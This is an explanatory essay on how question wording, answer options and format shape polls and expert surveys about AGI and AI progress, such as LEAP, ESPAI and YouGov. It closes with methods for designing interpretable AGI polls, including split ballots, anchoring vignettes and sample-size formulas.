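Even in 2025, people read the slow scenario in very different ways. Bouchard saw it as close to AGI, while Murphy and colleagues summarised it as a plateau "at close-to-current levels". Connacher Murphy, the report's first author, wrote in the discussion below Bouchard's post that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. One panelist thought even the moderate scenario sounded achievable "today", except perhaps for the robots, if companies made proper use of the latest technology. Panelists who disagree this much about what AI can do now could choose different scenarios in 2030 while looking at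 the same AI.

Murphy defended the options but noted that staff members' forum comments are not the institute's official position. Panelists had to choose the best match, so a world with less progress than the slow scenario would still count as "slow". A longer list of scenarios would take more effort to read, which can make answers worse. Other LEAP questions also let people forecast very little change.

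The best-match rule gives a sceptic a correct answer to choose. The options may still influence respondents, because someone can understand the rule and still take the lowest description as a hint about what is normal. The other LEAP questions can help check whether experts expect little progress overall, but they can't show how much this list affected the answers.

Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, offered a different defence, arguing that if most panelists had considered the slow scenario a very high bar, they would have given it much more than 28%. Bouchard replied that results from one version of a question can't show that the wording had no effect. If panelists had put 95% on "slow", someone could have argued that they had seen past the misleading options. Since either a high or a low figure could be used to defend the wording, neither is good evidence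 that it did no harm.

Bouchard is right about this, though the reply doesn't show that an effect exists. The 28% suggests that most panelists, having read all three descriptions, didn't see the slow one as almost unreachable, but it can't show what they would have answered if the list had started with a lower option. Tereick later agreed that an option for progress below all three scenarios might have improved the question.

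### An experiment on the lowest option

A split-ballot experiment could settle the dispute. Panelists would be randomly assigned to see either the original three descriptions or those three plus a fourth, in which AI in 2030 can do little more than it could in 2025. Both groups would give their own probability that each description will be the best match, so their beliefs about colleagues would not affect the comparison.

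In the group given three options, any outcome below the slow scenario counts as "slow". Adding a fourth, lower option should therefore take probability only from "slow", and the total for "moderate" and "rapid" should be the same in both groups. If that total was 70% with three options and 55% with four, the lack of a lower option must have raised it.

It would be harder to say why. The lowest description might have changed people's idea of normal progress, or they might have spread their percentages over the options they saw. To find out, the institute could give a third group an extra option at the top, such as AI that far exceeds the best humans at everything. That shouldn't change the figure for "slow". If the figure fell, the number of options would explain at least part of the result. Murphy wrote in the 2025 discussion that LEAP was already running tests of framing and would publish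 more about them.

### Consensus and majorities

Other AGI surveys have also asked about agreement. In autumn 2023, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future centre asked experts and analysts, "Will there be scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI has been achieved?" Of the 231 who answered, 45% thought it very or somewhat likely, 49% (about nine more people) thought it very or somewhat unlikely, and 6% didn't know.

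The 45% is the share of people who chose one of the two "likely" answers. It is neither a probability nor the share who expected AGI by 2040. Someone could answer "very unlikely" because they think AGI will arrive in 2035 but scientists will still be arguing about it in 2040. Someone else could expect scientists to agree by then that AGI has arrived, but think the scientists will be wrong. The centre nevertheless introduces the results by asking whether "nimble and reliable AGI" can be in wide use around the world by 2040, without mentioning consensus.

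"Consensus" also needs a definition. One respondent may consider two-thirds of scientists enough, while another may require nearly all of them. LEAP's 2026 question about AGI is clearer because respondents give the probability that more than half the panel will agree that AGI exists.

The experts' median year for AGI, 2050, is the year they expect a majority to agree that a system meets the definition. A panelist who expects a suitable system in 2040, followed by five years of argument about whether it qualifies, should answer 2045. The Forecasting Research Institute put the result under the heading "Most experts expect 'AGI' before 2100", which leaves out the need for majority agreement and any delay in reaching it. The delay might be short because the definition is quite specific, but checking a system against it would take a lot of testing, and panelists might not wait for the results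 or accept them.

The form of the question matters even for a respondent whose beliefs are settled. Suppose she gives AGI a 60% chance of existing by 2040. She expects 70% of experts to say it exists if it does, and 20% to say so if it doesn't.

| Question about 2040 | Her answer |
|---|---|
| Will AGI exist? | 60% chance |
| What share of experts will say that it exists? | 50% (0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20%) |
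| Will a majority of experts say that it exists? | 60% chance |
| Will at least 90% of experts say that it exists? | Almost certainly not |

In a poll about consensus, she would probably count as a sceptic, although she thinks AGI is more likely than not. If she expected only 45% of experts to recognise AGI when it existed, the probability she gave for a majority recognising it would also drop to almost zero, even though her view of the technology hadn't changed.

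### Why pollsters ask about other people's answers

Asking forecasters which description other experts will choose gives pollsters an outcome they can check, even when the concept is unclear. In 2030, people may still disagree about whether AI progress has been moderate or rapid, and no measurement will settle it. But the institute can count how many panelists choose each description. It can then reward the forecasters who were accurate, which gives people a reason to think carefully about their answers.

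Researchers have developed related methods for questions that take a long time to settle. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) discuss how to identify skilled forecasters when a tournament's questions may not have answers for many years. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* describes reciprocal scoring, in which top forecasters predict each other's judgments. Organisers can score those predictions once they collect the judgments, but they can't score forecasts on the LEAP scenario question until the vote in 2030.

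One commenter on titotal's post pointed out that a question about other people can also make an unpopular opinion easier to express. A researcher who is embarrassed to predict rapid progress may be more willing to predict that colleagues will call it rapid. Karger gave another reason for asking about the panel. Suppose one panelist, Bob, will say that progress was rapid whatever happens. We learn nothing about AI from Bob's own vote, but he may still be good at predicting how everyone else will vote.

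However, these forecasts also depend on what panelists think of their colleagues. Someone who forecasts a low share for "rapid" may doubt that AI will improve quickly, or may expect it to improve quickly while other experts keep raising their standards. They may also be thinking about who will still be on the panel in 2030. Even identical forecasts can reflect different beliefs. In titotal's example, two people both forecast a 50% chance of a "rapid" verdict, one because they think rapid progress is 50% likely and trust the panel to recognise it, and the other because they think the panelists will answer at random.

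titotal's solution is to ask about these beliefs separately. Panelists would first give their own probability for each scenario, then the chance that each would be the panel's most common choice, and finally the share of the panel that would agree with them if progress really was rapid. The institute could never score their own probabilities objectively, but it could check the forecasts about the panel in 2030.

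## Do wording effects mean that respondents have no settled view?

People can answer a poll question without already having an opinion on the subject. If many AI researchers do this when surveyed about the future of AI, it would explain why a change of format can double their forecasts. But people with real opinions also give different answers when the wording reminds them of different things, or when two similar questions have different meanings. The ESPAI results fit loosely held opinions better than no opinions, although they are also consistent with a lot of guessing.

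### Opinions about nothing

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse gave the name "non-attitudes" to answers with no opinion behind them. He studied Americans who had answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 65% took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had chosen a side at random. If some people have a fixed opinion and the rest choose at random, this implies that only about 30% have one (30% plus half of the other 70% makes 65%).

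The experiments on the fictitious Public Affairs Act are more direct evidence, because nobody could have had an opinion about it. A third of respondents gave one anyway, but only around one in ten or fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion. When the *Washington Post* repeated the experiment in 1995, 43% took a side, with 24% in favour of repealing the act and 19% against. The share taking a side rose to 53% when the question mentioned that President Clinton, or the Republicans in Congress, wanted to repeal it. Some people will evidently judge a law they know nothing about, especially if they get a hint. But most declined without one, and those who answered may have been guessing what such a law would do rather than choosing at random.

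The blogger Scott Alexander has a similar explanation for the 2016 ESPAI forecasts. In 2017 he pointed out on his blog, Slate Star Codex, that the dates for automating every task and every occupation were 77 years apart, which made it hard to argue that experts had a strong opinion. In a later essay, *Through a Glass Darkly*, he suggested that people often generate an opinion "on the fly". He compared the forecasts with a 2010 poll in which 70% of Americans supported letting "gay men and lesbians" serve in the military, but only 59% supported letting "homosexuals" serve. He argued that many of the AI experts had spent their careers on problems such as computer vision and might never have thought about human-level AI in the survey's terms.

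Alexander also suspected that respondents choose a number of years that sounds suitable for a hard but solvable problem, whatever the current date. He tested this with 32 narrower milestones that appeared in both the 2016 and the 2022 surveys. The forecast dates would move six years later if people repeated the same number of years, and wouldn't move if they had a particular date in mind and learned nothing new. The median shift was three years. By his count, AI had advanced about as fast as the 2016 respondents expected, so disappointing progress doesn't seem to explain the later dates.

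### Opinions with more than one side

The political scientist John Zaller argued in 1992 that most people have no fixed opinion but hold many "considerations", reasons for leaning one way or the other, and answer from the few that come to mind at the time. He and Stanley Feldman had asked people to describe their thoughts about a question, and many mentioned reasons on both sides.

Suppose a researcher knows six reasons to think machines will be able to do every task within 20 years and four reasons to doubt it. If she recalls three of the ten at random and goes with the majority, she'll say yes 67% of the time. If the question mentions surgeons, and this always reminds her of the same one of her four doubts, she'll say yes only when the other two things she recalls are both reasons for yes, which happens 42% of the time. The wording has lowered the chance that she says yes by 25 percentage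 points, although her knowledge and beliefs are the same as before.

Zaller's account offers another explanation for Converse's result. If nobody had a fixed answer but everyone gave their usual one 77% of the time, about 65% would take the same side twice. Since both explanations can produce the same figure, people who change their answers don't necessarily lack a view. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that much of the apparent instability came from vague questions, not from a lack of opinions.

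Alexander's example fits Zaller at least as well as Converse. He thought the friendlier or scarier term would sway undecided people but not committed supporters or opponents. The undecided people might have been inventing an answer, as Converse would suggest, or they might have had sympathies on both sides, as Zaller would.

### Different answers to different questions

One reader of Alexander's 2017 post replied that the two ESPAI questions differ because "every task" requires one AI that can take on any job without further development, while "every occupation" allows for many specialised machines that people would still have to design. The distinction is reasonable, though the definition of HLMI refers to "unaided machines" and doesn't specify a single system. But it makes the result harder to explain, because the specialised machines should arrive first, as the reader noted, and respondents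 expected them decades later.

A difference in meaning better explains the answers about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly accelerates the development of better AI. In 2023, according to Grace and colleagues, the median respondent thought there was about an even chance that an argument for such an explosion was broadly correct. Yet the median estimate of the chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI was only 10%. Alexander had found a similar contrast in the 2016 survey puzzling. However, the two questions were about different things. The argument covered a period of almost five years, began with the assumption that AI does nearly all research, and concluded that technological progress would speed up, not that AI would outclass every professional. The median estimate for AI vastly better than humans at all professions also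 rose to 60% when the period was 30 years instead of two. Someone with a clear and consistent view could have given all these answers.

### How to tell the explanations apart

The three explanations predict different results if researchers question the same people more than once:

| Explanation | Same question, several months later | A new wording | Both wordings side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prior opinion | Answers are almost unrelated | Even trivial changes can have large effects | People have no reason to defend either answer |
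| Mixed considerations | Answers vary around each person's usual one | Answers move towards whatever the wording brings to mind | Many people revise one answer to fit the other |
| Different questions | Answers stay much the same | Answers move in the direction the change in meaning implies | People keep both answers and can explain why |

ESPAI can't provide most of this evidence, because respondents see only one version of a question and few of them take part twice. About 45 of the 740 or so people who answered in 2022 had also answered in 2016. In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues matched 49 people's answers with those they had given in 2016, but the date they report is the group's combined forecast. That forecast could stay the same even if individual members changed their answers, so its stability wouldn't show that they have settled views.

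Stable averages are therefore much weaker evidence of settled opinions than they seem. They do show that the answers aren't arbitrary for the group as a whole, which is often all a pollster needs.

### Four questions about catastrophe

The best case for stability in ESPAI comes from its questions about human extinction and similar outcomes. In 2023, almost every respondent answered one of the first three questions below, chosen at random, as well as the fourth:

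| Outcome | Median chance | Respondents who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 51% |
| If HLMI is built, its long-run effect is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% | 38% |

The answers are much closer together than the dates for tasks and occupations. The third question's median, 10%, is twice as high as the others, but this exaggerates the difference in answers. Just over half of the respondents gave at least 10% on the third question, and slightly fewer than half did on the first. When most people choose round numbers, a difference of four percentage points in the share of respondents can double the median.

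The 100-year limit also had the effect it should. Extinction within a century can't be more likely than extinction at any time, and the share of respondents who gave it at least a 10% chance was six points lower. With 1,321 answers to the first question and 655 to the second, a gap that large would arise by chance only about once in 80 times, so at least some respondents must have taken the time limit into account. The question about losing control, however, moved answers in the wrong direction, which fits the idea that naming a specific danger makes people think of more reasons to worry.

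Similar medians might also mean that people treat 5% and 10% as all-purpose numbers for "unlikely but possible". All four questions ask for a percentage, so comparing them can't show whether that format affects the answers. The effect could be huge, since the version with odds and examples that Karger and colleagues tested lowered estimates almost a million-fold. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, replies that someone who meant 0.0001% would naturally enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. This is a good answer for people who round a tiny probability they have in mind, but it is less convincing for people who have no number in mind.

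The median can also stay the same when opinions change. It was 5% for the fourth question in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but between 2022 and 2023 the share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, and the average fell from 14% to 9%. The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues used nearly the same question but mostly a different definition of HLMI, and its median was 2%.

### Why trends can survive

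A poll question can show whether people's expectations are changing even if its wording makes everyone's forecast too late. Suppose AI researchers believe a milestone is 30 years away, and a year later they believe it is 20 years away. If the wording doubles every answer, the poll would record 60 years and then 40. Both forecasts and the size of the drop in years would be wrong, but the poll would correctly show that the expected wait had fallen by one third.

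Between 2022 and 2023, the ESPAI forecasts followed this pattern surprisingly well. The expected wait fell by about 35% both for HLMI, from 37 years to 24, and for full automation of labor, from about 142 years to 93. The dates moved earlier by very different amounts, 13 years for HLMI and 48 for full automation, which makes the forecasts seem to disagree more than they do about how much had changed. Both changes were statistically significant among respondents who had to supply years.

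Most of the people who answered in 2023 had not answered in 2022, and AI Impacts had expanded the survey from two publication venues to six. Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the four new venues had similar opinions to those from the original two, so the expansion probably didn't cause the shift.

From 2016 to 2022, answers to the two questions had moved in opposite directions. The expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 37, but the wait for full automation rose from 122 years to about 142. Only 97 people answered the full automation question in 2016 and 202 in 2022, so the rise may be chance. A pollster who had asked only one of the questions would still have reported a clear trend, but its direction would have depended on which question they asked. Agreement between two wordings, as in 2023, is much better evidence of a real change than a trend in one.

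Differences between groups can also persist across surveys. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI sooner than those who had studied in North America. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues found that the Asia group's forecasts were 49% shorter. That result was less secure, because only the question format had a significant effect when the analysis also included features of the survey. The fixed-probabilities format shortened forecasts by 57%.

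Keeping the wording constant makes answers comparable only if the wording affects everyone, or every year, in about the same way. If Zaller is right, its effect can change. After a year of headlines about redundancies, a question about "every occupation" may bring different things to mind than it did before, and the trend in answers will then partly reflect the headlines.

### Can a question plant the idea it asks about?

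Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the 2023 ESPAI questions and declined to answer them. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argues that asking researchers for the probability of extinction inherently promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence. He also objects to questions that told respondents to assume HLMI will be built, which not every AI researcher accepts. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it, partly because the survey never specified how AI would cause extinction.

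The assumption about HLMI doesn't seem to have inflated the answers. Only the fourth question in the table includes it, and that question had the smallest share of respondents who gave at least 10%. The assumption still affects how to interpret the result. Someone who gives HLMI a 50% chance of ever existing, and a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if it does, puts the overall chance of such an outcome from HLMI at 5%.

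Dietterich's main objection is harder to test, because all four questions mention extinction. Respondents who had never considered the possibility may have assumed that researchers wouldn't ask about it unless it was serious, and entered a small number to be safe, even though they could enter 0%.

Grace told Scientific American that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. Her *FAQ* defends the survey's methods at greater length. AI Impacts tested the questions on people who thought aloud as they answered, and kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting mainly worried researchers. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. Half of the respondents considered everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction. Among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about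 the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was still 5%.

This is strong evidence that a worried minority didn't produce the 5% by answering in greater numbers, but it doesn't show that respondents believed in a 5% risk before they saw the question. Dietterich could use the last result to support his objection, because one of the survey's examples of "very little" thought was "I can't remember thinking about this". A person who fits that description can hardly be reporting a settled estimate.

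AI Impacts could test the objection by asking a random group of researchers to list the most important long-run effects of advanced AI before any question mentions extinction. If few of them listed extinction but most later gave it a 5% chance, the 5% would be mainly a response to the question. Grace could still use the figure, to some extent, for her main purpose, which is to correct the claim that nobody who works on AI worries about extinction. That purpose requires only that many researchers don't dismiss the possibility when someone raises it. She lists the inconsistency of experts' predictions among the survey's most serious limitations and treats the exact numbers as rough estimates.

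### Consistent answers can be wrong

A forecast can be insensitive to wording and still be badly wrong. The 27-year forecast that Grace and colleagues collected in October 2023 gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem by about 2050. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's internal model resolved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids.

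Two months later, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after using two independent tools to confirm that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis and several programs to check the reasoning.

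The researchers' forecasts about mathematics were coherent. They expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top journal in 22 years and to solve the great open problems in 27. That order makes sense, because a proof of a great open problem such as the Riemann hypothesis is also worthy of a top journal. But the dates were decades too late, and comparing wordings would not have revealed the error.

One early success doesn't discredit a forecast of probabilities, because a fair test needs many forecasts. If the chance had been the same every year, a 50% chance within 27 years would have meant a 7% chance within the first three.

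In 2023, Alexander checked the forecasts for the 32 narrower milestones. Of the 2016 forecasts he could judge, six were too early and six too late, a good record. The 2022 forecasts did much worse. Nine of the milestones had already been reached, all before the dates respondents gave. No milestone could have arrived late yet, because none of the 2022 dates had passed when he wrote. But respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon, and good forecasters should expect at most about three such surprises among 32 milestones. The 2022 respondents also expected AI to play well enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although a program had beaten top professionals in 2019. AI Impacts used the same questions in both years, so the wording can't explain why the second group did so much worse.

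Answers that depend on the wording can also be accurate. In 2016, respondents asked for a year gave AI a 50% chance of classifying unfamiliar images by 2020, while those asked for a probability gave it a 50% chance by 2026. Alexander judged that AI managed it in 2021.

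## How can a poll on AGI be worded so that its result can be interpreted?

When someone tells a pollster that AGI exists, they may have a high opinion of today's AI or a lenient idea of what counts as AGI. Pollsters can learn which by testing the question in advance, giving random groups different wordings, asking people what they mean by AGI, and having everyone judge the same described systems. These methods all make a poll longer or more expensive, and some work less well in practice than in theory.

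### Listening to people answer

In a think-aloud interview, a volunteer reads a draft question and explains what they think it means and how they are reaching an answer. AI Impacts refined the ESPAI questions this way. An interviewer would soon notice if people read "artificial general intelligence" as "artificial intelligence in general", but the mistake would not be visible in a table of percentages.

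These interviews can reveal possible misreadings, such as taking the ESPAI question about occupations to be about employers' decisions, but the 69-year gap between the dates for tasks and occupations remained after the testing. AI Impacts also keeps its questions almost identical from year to year to measure change, so replacing a flawed question would make the results harder to compare with earlier years.

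A few interviews can miss a less common misunderstanding. If one person in four misreads a question, ten interviews have a 94% chance of including someone who does (1 − 0.75¹⁰). If only one in 20 misreads it, the chance is 40%. Interviews that go well can also be misleading. *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes* describes a quality-of-life study in which a small group of volunteers mostly understood the descriptions of invented patients as intended, but problems in the full study led the researchers to question whether the method was reliable.

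### Giving random groups different wordings

Randomly assigning people to different wordings of a question shows how much the result depends on the wording. In a March 2026 poll, the newsletter Strength In Numbers gave people one or two versions of the same broad policy question. It put unrelated questions between paired versions so that people wouldn't notice the pairing. Changing the wording moved answers on immigration and transgender rights by up to 60 points. Random assignment can't show whether such a gap is a framing effect or a change of meaning, so someone still has to compare the meanings of the versions.

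Pollsters can use the same method to measure people's tendency to agree. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* describes an experiment in which randomly assigned groups answered oppositely worded yes-or-no questions about conspiracy theories. The tendency to agree could raise the estimated number of believers in some theories by more than half. It was stronger among younger people and those with the least education. A poll that asks only "Is today's AI AGI?" might find more believers among the young partly because they are readier to say yes. Pollsters could detect this by asking half the sample "Does today's AI fall short of AGI?" instead.

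Some people would change their answers even to a perfectly clear question. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026) reports that about 25% of respondents answer differently when asked the same question twice. On a yes-or-no question, that would happen if people gave the opposite of their usual answer about 15% of the time (2 × 0.15 × 0.85 ≈ 0.25). If these slips were equally common in both directions, they would shrink a true 10-point gap between two wordings to about 7 points.

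### Asking people what they mean

A pollster can ask respondents what AGI means to them either before or after the main question. Someone who has just written "it must be able to learn any job" will probably apply that standard to the main question, when they might otherwise have answered from a vague impression. If the question about meaning comes second, someone who has said that AGI exists may describe a standard that justifies that answer. Randomising the order would show how much it affects the answers. If that isn't possible, asking about meaning afterwards is safer, because it keeps the main result comparable with other polls.

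The smoking study shows that a multiple-choice questionnaire can reveal how people understand a term. Pollsters could use a similar checklist to ask whether an AGI must be able to drive a car or learn a new job. It would be quick to answer but might suggest requirements that people had never considered. An open question would avoid this, but many people would leave it blank.

People can also reveal their standards by giving examples. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, describe an older technique in which respondents name, for instance, their most liberal and most conservative friends and then place themselves between the two. They warn that it often makes answers less reliable and fails when some respondents know more extreme people than others do. This would be a serious problem in a poll on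 AI, because only some respondents have seen unreleased models.

### Rating the same invented systems

King and colleagues proposed giving everyone the same examples. In their method, called anchoring vignettes, respondents rate themselves and then several invented people on the same scale. One set of vignettes was about how much say people have in government. All the invented people lacked clean drinking water, but Alison's neighbours were about to elect a candidate who promised to deal with it, while Moses couldn't vote and felt that nobody in the government cared. If two respondents understand Moses's situation the same way but rate it differently, they must be using the scale differently.

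The correction can reverse a result. According to *Anchoring Vignettes (II)*, Chinese respondents rated their say in government higher than Mexican respondents did. The order flipped after the ratings were corrected with vignettes, because Chinese respondents had lower standards for what counted as having a say.

For an AGI poll, the vignettes could describe three AI systems:

- System A drafts letters and answers questions about as well as an office trainee, and somebody has to check its work.
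- System B does almost any office task that takes a trained worker a day, as reliably as that worker, but can't take on a job it wasn't trained for.
- System C does every office job as well as the best specialists and can learn an unfamiliar one as quickly as they can.

Suppose three people rate the best AI available today, and then the three invented systems, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not AGI") to 5 ("definitely AGI"). Rating today's AI 4 or 5 counts as saying that AGI exists.

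| | Best AI today | System A | System B | System C | Does AGI exist? | Today's AI is level with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 4 | 2 | 4 | 5 | Yes | System B |
| Tom | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | No | System B |
| Ana | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | Yes | System A |

A yes-or-no poll would put Ruth and Ana on one side and Tom on the other, even though Ruth and Tom have the same opinion of today's AI and Ana's is lower. Their private thresholds for AGI differ. Ana would accept System A, Ruth would require System B, and Tom would require System C.

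With three vignettes, there are seven possible positions for today's AI, from below System A (1) to above System C (7). Ruth and Tom both put it at 4, and Ana puts it at 2. *Using Anchoring Vignettes to Adjust Self-Reported Personality* recodes answers from a five-point scale to a seven-point one in this way. Some answers don't fit a single position. If Ana had rated today's AI 5, it would be level with both System B and System C, so its position could be anywhere from 4 to 6. If someone rates System B below System A, they may have misread the descriptions or may care about a quality that the pollster left out.

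The method depends on two assumptions. Response consistency means that a person applies the same standard to the real case as to the invented ones. Someone who dislikes AI companies might violate this by underrating a real chatbot while judging System B only on its description. Vignette equivalence means that everyone understands a description the same way, apart from random error. An accountant and a hospital receptionist might picture different "office tasks".

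*Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* tested both assumptions among people aged 50 and over in eight African and Asian countries, using objective measures of their mobility and thinking. Both assumptions failed in comparisons between countries. Within countries, vignette equivalence held in some but not others. Vignettes are therefore a risky basis for concluding that Indians and Americans have different thresholds for AGI, and even comparisons within one country need checking.

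More detailed descriptions help people picture the same case, but *Challenges and lessons learned* points out that they can also make an invented patient seem less like the respondent, who may then use a different standard. A very detailed description of System B could similarly make it seem unlike any real product. *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes* notes that studies of written vignettes have had mixed results, and that vignettes are harder to answer than ordinary questions and take much longer.

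Pollsters can save time by showing the vignettes to only part of the sample, which may be enough to estimate how groups differ in their standards. This is better than combining the two ratings into one question, such as "Is today's AI more or less capable than System B?" *Improving Anchoring Vignettes* reports experiments in which such comparisons led to inconsistent and less informative answers.

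King and colleagues recommend asking about the real case before the vignettes. In an AGI poll, showing the vignettes first might encourage people to use the scale in the same way, but it would also give them a standard they wouldn't have in an ordinary poll.

Vignettes also don't remove the problem of defining AGI. King and colleagues acknowledge that vignettes measure only the concept that their descriptions define. Systems A, B and C all do office work, so a respondent who thinks AGI must be able to repair a sink can't express that view.

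### Asking about abilities

A pollster can also drop the label and ask what AI can do. In July 2026, YouGov asked 1,110 US adult citizens to compare AI with people, and published these results in *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump*:

| Comparison | AI is better | AI is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking, against the average person | 33% | 29% |
| Thinking, against the average college professor | 30% | 29% |
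| Questions that need factual knowledge | 44% | 18% |
| Questions that need complex reasoning | 33% | 28% |
| Questions that need creativity | 25% | 37% |

Many Americans evidently think AI is good at some things and poor at others, and a single question about AGI would not show this. Answers also depended on which humans AI was compared with. The share who thought AI was better at thinking exceeded the share who thought it was worse by 45 points when the comparison was with the average toddler, 27 points with the average high school student, and four points with the average person. Answers were almost the same for the average college professor as for the average person.

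Answers to concrete comparisons can also reflect unrelated opinions. In the same poll, 52% said AI thinks better than Donald Trump and 19% said it thinks worse, and Democrats were more likely than Republicans to favour AI over him. King and colleagues caution that concrete questions about a big concept tend to be more reliable without being more valid. For example, people may answer consistently about a list of ten skills that leaves out what they mean by general intelligence.

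The tense can make even a concrete question hard to interpret. YouGov's *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026), dated 21 November, asks whether AI "will be able to" solve problems "that the best human mathematicians can't". The future tense suggests that AI can't do so yet, but by then it had been solving famous open problems for months. Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* dates the change to around mid-May. In July, Fortune (2026) covered an AI solution to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem about polynomials. OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was certified on the same day as YouGov's question.

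Someone who had followed this news might say yes because AI already solves such problems, while others might say yes because they expect it to by 2050. The word "can't" is also ambiguous. It could mean that mathematicians have tried and failed, or that they could never succeed. A respondent who reads it the second way could know about all these proofs and still say no, because mathematicians might have found them eventually.

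People may also disagree about whether AI solved a problem if mathematicians helped. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) describes a debate about how to divide credit for the Navier–Stokes result between humans and machines.

A clearer question would be "Has AI solved a mathematical problem that leading mathematicians had tried and failed to solve?", with the options "yes, already", "not yet, but it will by 2030", "not yet, but it will after 2030", "it never will" and "not sure". Since AI has already done this, the share choosing "yes, already" would mainly measure how many people had heard the news and believed it, and the pollster should report it that way rather than as a forecast.

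### A model questionnaire

This draft asks whether AGI exists now. Each respondent sees one version, chosen at random.

| Version | Question | Answer choices |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined | Does artificial general intelligence (AGI) exist today? | Yes / No / Not sure |
| Defined | Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do at least 90% of the tasks in office jobs at least as well as a typical person paid to do them. Does AGI exist today? | Yes / No / Not sure |
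| Named system | The same definition, followed by: Is ChatGPT AGI today? | Yes / No / Not sure |
| Graded | Think of the most capable AI system that exists today. What share of the tasks in office jobs can it do at least as well as a typical person paid to do them? | Less than half / At least half, but less than 90% / At least 90%, but not all / All / Not sure |

The two versions of the question differ only in whether they define AGI. If 30% say yes without the definition and 20% say yes with it, people's own concepts of AGI are, on balance, more lenient than the pollster's. If 20% say yes to both versions, the definition may still have changed some answers from yes to no and as many from no to yes.

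As with the AIMS questions about sentience, the defined version should get at least as many yes answers as the version that names a system. If it gets more, some people probably think another system is AGI but the named one is not. If it gets fewer, and the gap is too large to be due to chance, naming the product must have changed how people answered.

A pollster can test for a framing effect by comparing answers to the defined and graded versions. Anyone who thinks the most capable system can do at least 90% of the tasks should say yes to the defined version, so the share who say yes should match the share who choose the top two levels in the graded version. A mismatch could arise because the graded version offers levels or because it leaves out the term "AGI". To separate these causes, the pollster could add a fifth version: "Does any AI system exist today that can do at least 90% of the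 tasks in office jobs at least as well as a typical person paid to do them?"

People who saw the undefined version would then explain what they mean by AGI and say whether Systems A, B and C would qualify. The most informative respondents are those whose thresholds seem to contradict their first answers. Someone who said AGI exists but wouldn't count System B as AGI evidently thinks today's best AI is better than System B. Someone who said AGI doesn't exist but would count System A thinks today's AI is worse than a trainee whose work needs checking.

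### How many people each version needs

The number of people needed per version depends on how small a difference the pollster wants to detect:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the true shares of people who would answer yes to each wording. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the poll an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (80% power).

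Detecting a difference between 20% and 10% requires n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.09) ÷ 0.01 = 196, or about 200 people per version. Detecting half that difference, between 20% and 15%, requires n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 902, or about 900 people per version, more than four times as many.

Real polls need more people, partly because pollsters give some respondents more weight than others to make the sample resemble the population. In YouGov's *Fields of Knowledge* (2025), the weights had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.933. Under a standard approximation, such weights multiply the required sample by 1 + 0.933² ≈ 1.87. Making three comparisons also increases the required sample if the pollster uses the Bonferroni correction to limit false positives.

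| People needed per version | 20% against 10% | 20% against 15% |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison, equal weights | 200 | 900 |
| Three comparisons, equal weights | 260 | 1,200 |
| Three comparisons, weights like YouGov's | 490 | 2,250 |

With four versions, the most demanding design needs about 9,000 people, which is feasible for a large polling company. In February 2026, YouGov (2026) put a question about AI and education to 9,242 US adults, enough for about 2,310 per version. Surveys of experts have fewer respondents to divide. ESPAI received 2,778 responses from the roughly 20,000 researchers contacted in 2023, which would give fewer than 700 per version. A survey of that size could easily detect a 10-point difference but could well miss a five-point one.

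These sample sizes are for comparing wordings. If the respondents come from a panel that people chose to join, randomly assigning them to versions still makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't make the percentages accurate for the whole country.

### What to publish

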